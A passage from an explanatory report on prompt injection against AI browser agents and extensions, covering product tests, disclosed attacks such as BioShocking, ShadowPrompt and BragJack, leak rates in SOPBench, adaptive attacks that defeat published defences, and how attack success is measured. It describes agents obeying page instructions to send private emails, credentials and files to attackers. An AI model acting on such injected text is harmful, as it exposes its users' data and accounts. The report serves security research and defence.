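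The instructions for the two sessions also differed. For classification, the model received definitions and examples of prompt injection and only had to judge the page. For the task, it was told to complete every step with the available tools without stopping for confirmation, and it was not asked to look for attacks. Chen and colleagues did not test how much of the gap came from this difference. But the task session is closer to ordinary use, because someone who asks whether a path is open does not first ask the assistant to check the page for hostile instructions.

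## What an extension's permissions add to the harm

When an assistant follows a stranger's instruction, the damage depends on what the assistant can do. If it can only write in a sidebar, the reader of the travel blog sees a recommendation for a guesthouse and may ignore it. If it can also open the reader's email and send messages, a similar comment could get it to forward the reader's emails to the commenter.

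The agent can do this without the reader's password. When someone logs in, a website usually stores a cookie, a small piece of data that identifies the user, and the browser sends it back with later requests to that site. An agent that opens the email site in the same browser is therefore already logged in, and the site can't easily distinguish the agent's clicks from the reader's.

To steal data, an attacker needs the agent to follow instructions in the attacker's text, read something private and put it where the attacker can collect it. A public comment box or a form on the attacker's own page is enough for the last step. The same-origin policy restricts websites' scripts, but it doesn't stop users from copying text from one site to another, and an agent can do the same on their behalf.

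### Tests of seven products

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tested how far seven AI products respect the boundary between sites. Six were assistants built into browsers, and the seventh, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, was an extension. The University of Washington researchers ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each product.

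The researchers built small web pages about a fictional person called Alice. The main page said that Alice liked cats, and a frame inside it, which came from a different site, said that she liked horses. If an assistant included horses when asked which animals Alice liked, it had read across the boundary between the two sites. Koalas appeared only in another tab, donkeys only in hidden text, and pigs only if the page recognised the user's cookie. They recorded a "yes" if an assistant did something even once, and tried at least three more times in new conversations before recording a "no", so a "no" doesn't prove that the assistant can't do it.

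| Product | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Reads passwords shown as dots | Types into pages for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Through chat memory | No | After switching to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | No | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | Yes |
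| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | No | Yes, except passwords |

All seven assistants read pages as the logged-in user saw them, so they could read private content. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read the hidden text.

Firefox was the most restrictive. Its assistant received a page only when the user clicked a "Summarize page" button. Firefox then wrote a prompt, visible to the user, that contained the main page's text and left out any frames. Ordinary software set this limit, so no wording on a page could change it. Where a product has access to content but its model does not use it, the limit is only as reliable as the model's training. The tests could not always show which kind of limit applied. Atlas without Agent Mode sometimes included text from frames in early trials but not in the final ones, which suggests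 that the restriction came from the model.

### The theft from ChatGPT Atlas

Atlas in Agent Mode did the three things the attack required: it read frames from other sites, typed into pages and followed instructions it found there. Roesner and Kohlbrenner set up a page containing a frame from another site and a simple injected instruction, then asked Atlas to summarise it. Atlas summarised both the page and the frame and entered the summary into the page's form, which sent the frame's content to the researchers' server.

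The attack also worked in reverse, with the frame taking content from the page around it. This is more worrying because advertisements often sit in frames on pages that show private information. A hostile page would have less to take from a frame, since sites that handle private data usually refuse to appear inside another site's frame or show nothing personal there. The researchers used only their own pages and accounts and did not measure how often the attack succeeded.

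Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met the same preconditions, since all three read frames from other sites and could type into pages. But their models refused when Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked them to do whatever a page instructed. The researchers did not try a more persuasive injection, because they were studying the software around the model. They concluded that in these products the same-origin policy is only as strong as the model's resistance to injection.

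Later demonstrations suggest that this resistance was not enough. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Zenity Labs presented attacks it calls PleaseFix. According to Notebookcheck, Zenity used ordinary content, such as an email or a calendar invitation, to take over all three of these assistants, plus Atlas and Copilot in Edge. PointGuard AI's *PleaseFix Hijacks Agentic Browsers Without User Approval* adds that asking the user for approval did not reliably stop every attack. Copilot could not type into pages in the Washington tests, so either Zenity's attack worked differently or the product had changed since then.

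### An assistant built as an extension

Claude for Chrome was the only product tested that could insert its own JavaScript into a page. It could do this because it is an extension with permission for all sites, and when the researchers asked, it ran code even inside frames from other sites. In the tests the code did nothing worse than change a background colour, but code inserted into a bank's page can generally do whatever the bank's own code can do there, without using the buttons a person would see.

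The researchers also tested whether a frame could use this ability to change the page around it. Claude followed the frame's instructions to add text to the outer page, but only after the user confirmed, so this was not a complete attack. The researchers had also turned on a setting that lets Claude act without asking, which Anthropic labels high risk, so someone using more cautious settings would face less risk than these results imply. Anthropic also says it blocks Claude from some sensitive sites, such as banks.

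In their advice to users, last updated in April 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner "particularly caution against" Claude for Chrome because of what it can do as an extension. They consider Atlas, Comet and Chrome with Gemini riskier than the assistants in Brave, Edge and Firefox, which can do less. In their paper, they go further and recommend that users avoid browsers with AI agents for now. Microsoft, which makes Edge, funded part of the work through gifts, but the researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the results.

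### Mixed-up memories

An assistant can also carry information between sites through its memory. Atlas, Gemini and Comet all drew, at least sometimes, on earlier conversations about other sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet correctly listed seven animals that Alice liked, using information from pages the researchers had visited earlier.

An attacker could exploit this without giving the model any instructions. For example, a user might visit a fake bank site that displays a false telephone number. The assistant may identify the site as fake at the time but later retrieve the number from memory without its source. If the user then asks for the bank's number, the assistant may give the false one. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe this as a possibility and did not test it as an attack, but they found that Atlas sometimes mixed up which page information had come from.

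### How the companies responded

The researchers informed all seven companies more than 60 days before publication. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent what the researchers called "thoughtful responses". OpenAI declined the report for not including a full end-to-end prompt injection attack. The University of Washington says that Perplexity also declined it, and that Anthropic and the makers of Firefox did not respond.

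OpenAI's reason reflects a disagreement about what counts as the flaw. A company can argue that access across sites is a feature, because a user who asks for a summary of a page may well want the frames included, and many useful tasks combine information from several sites. On that view, the flaw is any injection that gets through, and the company can deal with each one as it appears. Roesner and Kohlbrenner accept that the access is useful, but object that it leaves the user with no other protection when the model fails.

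### SOPBench

The Washington tests showed what the products could do, but not how often private data would leak. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) introduced SOPBench, a set of tests that measures how often it does. An agent keeps a history of its work, so the details of an email it has just read are still part of the model's input when it moves to another site.

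Most of the tests used imitation websites with invented personal data. In each run, the agent first did a harmless task on a page with private information, such as an email account, a bank or a pharmacy. It then did another harmless task on a page where people post or submit text, such as Reddit or Google Forms. The second page contained an instruction to reveal the private information. Wang and colleagues counted a violation only if the agent wrote into the second page exactly the data the attacker wanted.

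The researchers tested Atlas and Comet by hand, running each of 50 combinations of pages three times. Atlas, using GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, or 66 percent. Comet, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, leaked it in 92 of 150, or 61 percent. The researchers wrote the injections by hand and had not refined them by trial and error against either product.

Results varied with the page where the attacker's text appeared. Atlas leaked data in 29 of 30 runs on Google Forms, but in only 12 of 30 on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In the test, the attacker could write the whole form, but only a post or comment on GitHub. The task may also have contributed, because filling in a form often involves entering information about the user.

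Wang and colleagues also found violations with no attacker involved. They tested BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an AI agent, on posting pages that displayed a private page in a frame. The user asked the agent to summarise the whole page and enter the summary in a text box. With all three models, the agent copied private data from the frame into the outer site every time. When the agent visited the two pages one after the other, with no injected instruction, the researchers saw no violations.

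The 100 percent rate overstates the danger, because the agent did what the user literally asked and many private pages would not load in another site's frame. The finding still matters because a user may not realise that part of a page belongs to another site, and so may approve a transfer without knowing it. A model that ignored every injected instruction would still transfer the data. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues propose SOPGuard, a check outside the model that prompts the user before data crosses between sites.

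### BioShocking and the persuaded model

In many attacks on browser agents, the software delivers the page correctly, but the page's content manipulates the model. LayerX, a browser-security company, demonstrated this with an attack called BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reported the attack on 24 June.

LayerX built a web page that posed as a puzzle game in which wrong answers won, such as five for two plus two. A user then asked an AI agent to play. After the agent had learned the rule, the game sent it to the user's work account on GitHub to copy login details from a plain text file that LayerX had set up for the test. All six products tested (Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension) copied the details and gave them to the game.

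According to LayerX, the agents applied the game's logic instead of their safety rules. This is plausible, but LayerX doesn't describe testing a page that made the same request without a game, so the game's contribution is uncertain. It also gives no success rate. The role of permissions is clearer. The game's page could not read the user's GitHub account, but the agent could because the user was logged in.

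LayerX reported the problem to five of the companies in October 2025 and to Anthropic in January 2026. It lists the problem as fixed in Atlas, "closed / ignored" by Perplexity and "patch failed" for Anthropic's extension. It says the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma did not respond.

### ShadowPrompt and the trusted address

An assistant can also do harm when its model behaves as it should. Anthropic's Chrome extension could receive prompts from Anthropic's web pages, and it accepted them from any address within claude.ai. One of those addresses ran another company's software, which had a bug that let outsiders run their own code there. Together, the two flaws let any website send the extension a prompt as though the user had typed it.

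The security company Koi found the problem and called it ShadowPrompt. A user had only to visit the attacker's page. "No clicks, no permission prompts," Koi researcher Oren Yomtov told The Hacker News (2026). Koi said an attacker could have read files in Google Drive and stolen the tokens that give access to a Gmail account, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw enabled zero-click prompt injection attacks*. The Chrome Web Store listed more than 3 million users of the extension, all of them potentially exposed.

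In ShadowPrompt, the extension itself presented the attacker's words as the user's request, so the model had no reliable evidence that they came from someone else. With the guesthouse comment, a good model has a chance of recognising that the text does not come from the user, because it reaches the model as part of a web page.

The repair was also simpler, because programmers could find the faulty rule about addresses and replace it. Koi reported the problem on 26 December 2025, according to BeyondMachines. Koi's timeline, as Penligent gives it, shows that the extension was fixed on 15 January 2026 and the other company's software on 19 February, both before the public disclosure in March.

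### BragJack and other attacks between extensions

Someone who installs an AI assistant often has other extensions in the same browser. BragJack, an attack that Gal Weizman of Forever Security disclosed in September 2026, exploits this. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) describes the design that made the attack possible. Each assistant has one part in the browser, which can read pages or take actions, and another on the servers of the company that makes it, which decides what to do. The browser part accepts commands only from a particular web page belonging to that company.

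Another extension cannot command the assistant directly, but it may have permission to change web pages, including the trusted page. Weizman's extension used two common permissions to insert its own code into that page and send commands as if it were the company. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, calls this "Prompt Forcing", because the extension gives the agent complete instructions without having to hide them in something the agent reads.

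The consequences of BragJack depended on what each assistant could do. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the computer, take screenshots and turn on the camera and microphone, but it could not control the AI agent. In Comet, it could control the agent, read files and see the user's browsing history. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome (also called Claude for Chrome), it could control the agent but did not gain access to files or the camera. An extension that can change every web page can already read much private information, but BragJack added powers that Chrome would not normally give an extension, such as reading local files.

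Google fixed the flaw in Chrome in early January 2026, after Weizman reported an earlier version of the attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the flaw in Edge, which was rated 4.2, on 2 July. The findings for the other three products rest on Forever Security's own account, although all five companies paid it a reward. The rewards ranged from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet.

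LayerX's earlier *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* showed that even an extension with no special permissions could enter a prompt in ChatGPT, collect the answer and delete the conversation. The extension could also ask Google's Gemini about a user's email and documents through the assistant's side panel. The assistant's text box was part of the web page, so other extensions could write in it.

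In May 2026, LayerX disclosed a flaw called ClaudeBleed, which let any other extension take over Anthropic's Chrome extension, according to CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension*. The attack combined an extension's interference with the input and a fault in Anthropic's software, which checked that a message came from the claude.ai site but not whether Anthropic's code or another extension's had sent it. LayerX recommended also checking the sender's identity, according to VPNCentral's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions*. In July, *Claude’s AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that a simple bypass could still push Claude into tasks involving Gmail and calendars. The Manifold Security researchers who found the bypass said they had alerted Anthropic several times.

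The harm can also extend beyond the browser. *ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, November 2026) describes how an extension could misuse Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to an AI agent on a computer. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could make that agent run code, even on another computer signed in to the same account, so a malicious extension on someone's home computer could reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features also let web pages direct an agent on the user's computer.

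### What a better model would fix

A model better at ignoring instructions in web pages would have helped against BioShocking, the Atlas theft and the attacks in SOPBench, because in each case the model had at least some evidence that the instruction came from a page and not from the user. Such a model would be useful even if some attacks still worked. The people OpenAI paid to attack its trained model still succeeded on more than a tenth of tasks.

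A better model would have done little to stop ShadowPrompt, because the extension presented a stranger's prompt to the model as if it came from the user. A better model might have refused an obviously dangerous request, such as one to send someone a password. But people often ask an assistant to summarise their latest emails, and a model that refused such requests would be of little use. The fix was for the extension to check more carefully who was sending the prompt.

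The same applies when another extension alters the input. In Chrome, BragJack could read files and turn on the camera without controlling the AI agent, so the model's judgement made no difference. Browser makers have to prevent this kind of attack by protecting the assistant from other extensions.

Confusing these faults can give companies a false sense of security. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks* (Borah, 2026) argues that businesses make this mistake when they assess a browser agent by its permissions and known bugs. According to Borah, this approach led to two rounds of successful patches in 2026 and "no reduction in exposure". An update can remove a bug like ShadowPrompt completely without making the model any harder to persuade, and training that does make it harder to persuade can leave the bug in place.

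The violations during harmless use in SOPBench happened because the agent could read from one site and write to another. Unlike in the attacks, nobody had persuaded the model, impersonated the user or altered the input. The agent's access to multiple sites also determined how much damage the attacks could do, whichever flaw the attacker exploited.

### Harm to users so far

The attacks described above are demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell security products. According to The Hacker News, nobody has seen BragJack used in a real attack, and PointGuard AI says that the PleaseFix research did not confirm widespread exploitation. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* and the collection by Chen and colleagues both report that attackers place instructions for AI agents on live websites. These instructions are evidence of attempts, but they don't show that an agent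 obeyed or that a user lost anything.

The better-documented harm comes from malicious extensions that copy what people tell an AI. Microsoft investigated extensions that collected users' conversations with ChatGPT and DeepSeek and the addresses of pages they visited, according to VPNCentral's *New “prompt poaching” attack steals AI chats through malicious browser extensions*. Such conversations can include a company's unpublished code or internal plans. Underhill (2026), in *LayerX Finds Malicious ChatGPT Extensions Hijack User Accounts*, reported another campaign in January, then at an early stage, in which extensions posing as ChatGPT tools took over users' accounts. The attackers did not have to deceive a model, because users had installed the extensions themselves.

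## How resistance to attack is measured

A demonstration such as LayerX's puzzle game shows that an attack can work, but not how often. To compare products or check whether an update helped, researchers need an attack success rate, which is the share of attempts or test cases in which the attacker achieves a stated goal. A rate of 2 percent may mean that a product is hard to attack or that the attacks in the test were weak.

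### What the rate depends on

The choice of test attacks can determine how resistant a system appears. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of a browser agent on two sets of hostile pop-ups. The older pop-ups openly stated the harmful task. The new ones looked like ordinary notices, such as a request to sign in again, and only the page's code revealed where the button led. A detector called WARD-2B stopped every attack in the older set. In the new set, attacks succeeded in 87.0 percent of runs with the detector and 89.3 percent without it.

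The definition of success matters as much. On the older pop-ups, an undefended agent tried to follow the injected instruction in 98.8 percent of runs but completed the attacker's task in only 35.1 percent. Most of the failures to complete it came from tasks that also required deleting or editing a file. A report could give either figure as the attack success rate.

Many tests use a language model to judge whether each attack succeeded. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such judges can be fooled, and they checked every successful attack by hand. Zhang and colleagues judged success from records of page addresses, the agent's actions and requests to the attacker's site. This is more reliable but still approximate, because they counted an agent as compromised if it typed anything into a fake login form.

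The share of attempts that succeed can be much lower than the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each. When Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier model, ran without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 81 scenarios, or 63 percent. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, one attempt out of 1,290 succeeded.

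### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one does not change the chances of the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an attack that works 0.5 percent of the time, this gives

1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39 for 100 attempts, and

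1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99 for 1,000 attempts.

A success rate of 0.5 percent is realistic. Single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded at that rate in another test in the same system card, which used attacks collected by the security company Gray Swan. At that rate, the formula predicts a 7.2 percent chance of at least one success in 15 attempts, and the measured figure was 5.5 percent.

An attacker on the web can make many attempts with a single comment, because each assistant that reads the page is a new attempt. If 1,000 assistants read the comment and each has a 0.5 percent chance of obeying it, the expected number of successes is five, whether or not the attempts are independent.

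The chance of at least one success in a series of attempts depends on whether the attempts are independent, and real attempts are not. Some tasks are easier to attack than others, so successes cluster on those tasks. VentureBeat reported that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. If attempts were independent, that rate would give an 86 percent chance of at least one success after ten attempts and near certainty after 200. The measured figure after 200 was 78.6 percent, so repeated attempts apparently did little to help the attacker on some tasks.

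When successful attacks cluster on a few targets, the formula overstates the chance of breaking into a randomly chosen target, but some targets are far weaker than average. In the browser test, 3.70 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards. All of these successes fell in 11 of the 129 scenarios, where more than four in ten attempts succeeded on average. If the successes had been spread at random, they would have affected about 40 scenarios.

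If an attacker learns from each failure and improves the next attempt, later attempts are more likely to succeed than the first, so the formula understates the risk.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

A fixed test runs the same list of attacks against every product. It is easy to repeat and makes products easy to compare, but developers can train their models on the list, and real attackers don't have to limit themselves to those attacks. An adaptive attacker knows how a defence works and revises the attack in response.

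Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences in this way. Ten were meant wholly or mainly to stop prompt injections, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, were meant to stop jailbreaks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

For the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an attack, scored the result and used the score to produce a better one. Depending on the defence, the program used gradients, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or a search in which a language model rewrote the most promising attempts. The team also held an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences by hand.

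| Defence | Approach | Success of the automated adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% for both |
| RPO | Changes to the prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training on attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Training on attacks | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Separate detector | Above 90% for all three |
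| PIGuard | Separate detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Every case tested |
| MELON | Hidden check | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Attacks had succeeded far less often in fixed tests such as AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks with ready-made injections. Those injections succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a rate of 2 percent.

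Nasr and colleagues considered attackers with three levels of access: full knowledge of the model, the model's outputs with their probabilities, or the outputs alone. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. When they attacked the detectors, the program had access to each detector's confidence score, which a commercial product would normally hide. The results for MELON, which protected the open model Llama 3.3 70B, suggest that such information helps but is not essential. The attack succeeded 76 percent of the time before the program had any information about the defence.

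On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 percent of cases, while the contestants found a working attack in all of them. A defence can therefore withstand a good automated attack and still have weaknesses that people can find. The comparison is between one program and hundreds of people, so it doesn't show that a typical person is the better attacker.

The rates can't be used to rank the twelve defences, because the team mostly kept each original paper's own tests and chose whichever attack seemed most promising against each defence. PIGuard's 71 percent, for example, may reflect a less suitable attack. More generally, an attack can prove that a defence is weak but not that it is strong, since a failure may only mean that the attacker was not good enough. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do in a defence's favour is "fail to prove that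 the defense is broken".

### Pop-ups rewritten for each defence

Most of the defences in that study deal with text. Zhang and colleagues at the University of Utah extended adaptive testing to agents that look at screenshots. Their test, AdaptiveVPI, appeared in November 2026 and contains 360 web pages based on ten real websites. Half the pages are for agents that see only a screenshot, and half are for agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and links. Each page shows a pop-up whose button leads to a file download, a fake login form or a request for permission.

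The attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but can't access its parameters. After each failure, a language model rewrites the pop-up using the defence's explanation or the agent's response. It has up to ten rounds, including the original version, and can't change the user's task or the attacker's goal.

Zhang and colleagues measure success at three levels:

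- **Diversion:** the agent reaches the attacker's page.
- **Engagement:** the agent clicks, types or otherwise interacts there.
- **Compromise:** the agent requests the file, types into the login form or grants the permission.

The rewritten pop-ups compromised the screenshot agent an average of 91.87 percent of the time across ten defence configurations, and the other agent 91.99 percent of the time across eleven. Adaptation explains only a small part of these rates, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 92.0 and 89.3 percent of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely reduced that. Averaging the published rates for the original pop-ups over the same defences gives about 78 and 81 percent.

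Adapting the attack raised its success rate most where a defence had been working. With SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots, the original pop-ups succeeded 24.3 percent of the time against the screenshot agent and 15.9 percent against the agent with the list of buttons. After rewriting, the rates were 78.3 and 80.6 percent. With DeAction, which checks each action against the user's request, the rate rose from 60.9 to 88.3 percent for the screenshot agent but only from 70.4 to 74.1 percent for the agent with the list of buttons.

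The three levels help to show what stopped an attack. In runs that had an attacker's page, the agent with the list of buttons and no defence always reached the page but interacted with it only 84.7 percent of the time. A defence tested only on final outcomes could get credit for stopping attacks that would have failed anyway.

A detector can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking too much. Zhang and colleagues retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, and the original pop-ups' success rate fell to zero. But the detector's false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it wrongly flagged, rose from 1.1 percent to 38.9 percent on harmless pop-ups for the screenshot agent and 76.7 percent for the other agent. The researchers do not report rewriting the attacks again to target the retrained detector, so the zero success rate comes from a fixed test.

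Both agents ran on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, so the results are weak evidence of how a leading commercial model would do. The rewritten pop-ups also worked on two other models, Gemma 4 12B and Muse Glimmer 30B, with average compromise rates between 83.9 and 94.7 percent. Those averages cover only pages that had already worked on Qwen in at least two of three runs.

### Real injections, revised up to 64 times

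The most direct comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks on browser agents comes from BrowseSafe-Adapt, which Chen and colleagues published in October 2026 alongside their collection of injections from live websites. They chose 1,024 tasks and tried each on agents built on seven models. The first attempt used the injection as found. If it failed, one language model reviewed what the agent had done and others revised the injection's wording, formatting or position. This continued until the attack succeeded or reached 64 attempts.

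The attacker had no access to the target model's internals, but it could watch the agent's whole run, learn which parts of the goal were still unmet, and restart from the same point. Every task ran in a closed test environment with invented private data.

| Model behind the agent | First attempt, original injection | Within 64 attempts | Goals that changed only the answer | Goals that changed something in an application |
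|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.9% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.0% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.9% | 95.0% | 96.9% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 95.4% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The average after revision was 78.79 percent. The fixed test would not even have ranked the models reliably. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2 looked almost equally safe on the first attempt, but revised attacks succeeded far more often against Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than GPT-5.5 on the first attempt but much better after the attacks were revised.

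By the repetition formula, the attack success rate against GPT-5.5 would have reached about 27 percent if all 64 attempts had been independent and no better than the first. The measured rate was 65 percent, so revision made the attacker's later attempts much better. For Claude Sonnet 5, the formula predicts 73 percent, more than twice the measured rate, so many of its tasks must have been hard to attack no matter how many times the attacker tried.

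For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, most of the increase came in the first eight attempts, which brought the rate to 78.91 percent. The remaining 56 added less than 15 points, so an attacker limited to eight attempts would have done nearly as well as one allowed 64.

For attackers, changing only the agent's answer was easier than changing something in an application, such as a file or message. This agrees with the results of McCauley and colleagues.

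Chen and colleagues counted a task as a success if any attempt worked, so their 78.79 percent is the share of tasks on which the attacker eventually got through. It does not measure how often the final injection would work on a new visitor. Because a model's output is partly random, some successful injections might fail if the attacker used them again. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by testing each chosen pop-up in three new runs.

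### How much help the attacker gets

One objection to all three studies is that real attackers rarely get so much feedback. Anthropic calls the assumptions behind its own adaptive tests "deliberately permissive". In those tests, the attacker can try many times and practises on the same scenarios that determine the score. Anthropic argues that a real attacker usually doesn't know the details of the target system, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

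The objection is weaker for browser extensions than for a company's private system, because an attacker can practise on the same extension in private. Even if an attacker can't query the target, an attack developed on another model may succeed, as the transferred pop-ups did.

An attacker who practices privately still doesn't know what the victim will ask, what else will be in the conversation or which version of the model will be running that day. In the studies, the user's task stayed the same throughout the search, but a commenter on the travel blog would need wording that works whether the reader asks about the path, the weather or the bus home. The company that runs the model might also notice an account repeatedly sending it hostile pages.

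Fixed tests, which replay known injections, show roughly how well a product resists attacks already in circulation, such as those Chen and colleagues found on live websites. Adaptive tests show what a determined attacker could do with time to prepare. Neither measures the chance that a person will be harmed on an ordinary day, because that also depends on how many hostile pages there are and who visits them.

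Attackers could also exceed the success rates measured with adaptive attacks. Zhang and colleagues note that their attacker was limited to one search of up to ten rounds per page, so a more persistent attacker could succeed more often.

### The rates that developers publish

Anthropic has published attack success rates for browser use since it released a preview of its Chrome extension in August 2025. The test at that time had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and 23.6 percent of the attacks succeeded without safeguards.

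When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it reported results from an automated attacker that tried and combined techniques known to work, with 100 attempts in each test environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0 percent for the model on its own, 7.6 percent with the extension's old safeguards and 1.4 percent with new ones. Against the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8, 10.8 and 1.9 percent. The rates cover only attacks that each model encountered, so an injection that the agent never reached did not count as a failure for the attacker.

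The July 2026 system card used the 129 scenarios described earlier, with attacks by professional testers. Anthropic says it kept these scenarios out of training and chose only scenarios in which the attack reached the model. The table gives the results for models using extended thinking, which lets them reason at length before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
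|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Auto mode uses detectors to check what the model reads and a classifier that can block its actions. The four models in the table can be compared fairly because they all faced the same test. Mythos 5 did far worse than Sonnet 5, which shows that a more capable model is not necessarily harder to attack.

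Rates from different dates can't be compared fairly because the scenarios, the attackers and the number of attempts all changed between tests. Without safeguards, the rates went from 23.6 percent to 8.0, up to 31.5 and down to 3.70, but the rise to 31.5 percent doesn't show that Opus 4.8 was less secure than the model in the 2025 preview.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* took the zeros for auto mode as a sign that Anthropic might have overcome the problem. The zeros are an improvement on the 2025 results with safeguards, even allowing for the change of test. However, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, the true success rate for similar scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3 percent. The card also does not say whether the testers could adapt their attacks to auto mode itself, and Nasr and colleagues found that other defences failed against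 attacks adapted to them.

These figures are hard to compare with results from OpenAI and Google. According to VentureBeat, the Opus 4.8 card, unlike other developers' cards, gave separate results for each setting, such as coding and browsing. The setting makes a large difference. In coding, the card reported that 7.03 percent of single attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded, less than a quarter of the browser figure. OpenAI reported a perfect score for its trained version of GPT-5-Mini on an internal set of injections, but that score measures the share of attacks resisted and comes from a fixed test that outsiders can't repeat.

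The Gray Swan test in Anthropic's July card compares models from different companies. It uses 1,130 attacks that people devised in a contest, in 28 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. Within 15 attempts, an attacker had a 2.0 percent chance of success against Claude Opus 5, 16.5 percent against Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this would tend to favour its rivals. But the attacks were a fixed set, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had been a target in the contest that produced them, so Anthropic says Gemini's result is not directly comparable.

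Two careful measurements of the same model can differ widely. The attack success rate for Claude Sonnet 5 was 0.93 percent in Anthropic's browser test and 30.7 percent in Chen and colleagues' BrowseSafe-Adapt. Anthropic's figure is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the BrowseSafe-Adapt figure is the share of tasks on which any of 64 attempts succeeded. Anthropic's figure rises to 7 percent when counted by scenario, and the BrowseSafe-Adapt figure falls to 7.9 percent when only goals that changed something in an application are counted. These adjusted figures may be close by coincidence, since the tests still differed in their tasks, attackers and number of attempts.

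Anthropic ran its browser test in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent. Cowork's detectors are always on, so the results without safeguards don't describe any customer's use. Auto mode adds a classifier that blocks actions, but users can work without it. Many people would use Cowork with only the detectors, and the card gives no browser success rate for that setup.

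## Defences and what each one stops

A developer can try to stop a hostile comment when the page arrives, while the model processes it, before the browser carries out an action, or when data is about to leave one site for another. Each defence lets different attacks through, so combining them makes sense. They also inconvenience users in different ways, for example by blocking pages, interrupting the user or preventing the assistant from finishing some tasks.

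### Detectors that screen pages

A detector is a classifier that labels a page as hostile or harmless before the assistant acts on it. Detection is difficult because ordinary pages are full of instructions, such as button labels, recipes and help text. When Chen and colleagues asked general-purpose models to pick out the hostile pages, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 19 to 21 percent of the clean ones, depending on the page format. Claude Opus 5.5 wrongly flagged only 4 to 5 percent, but its published accuracy implies it missed about a fifth of the hostile HTML pages.

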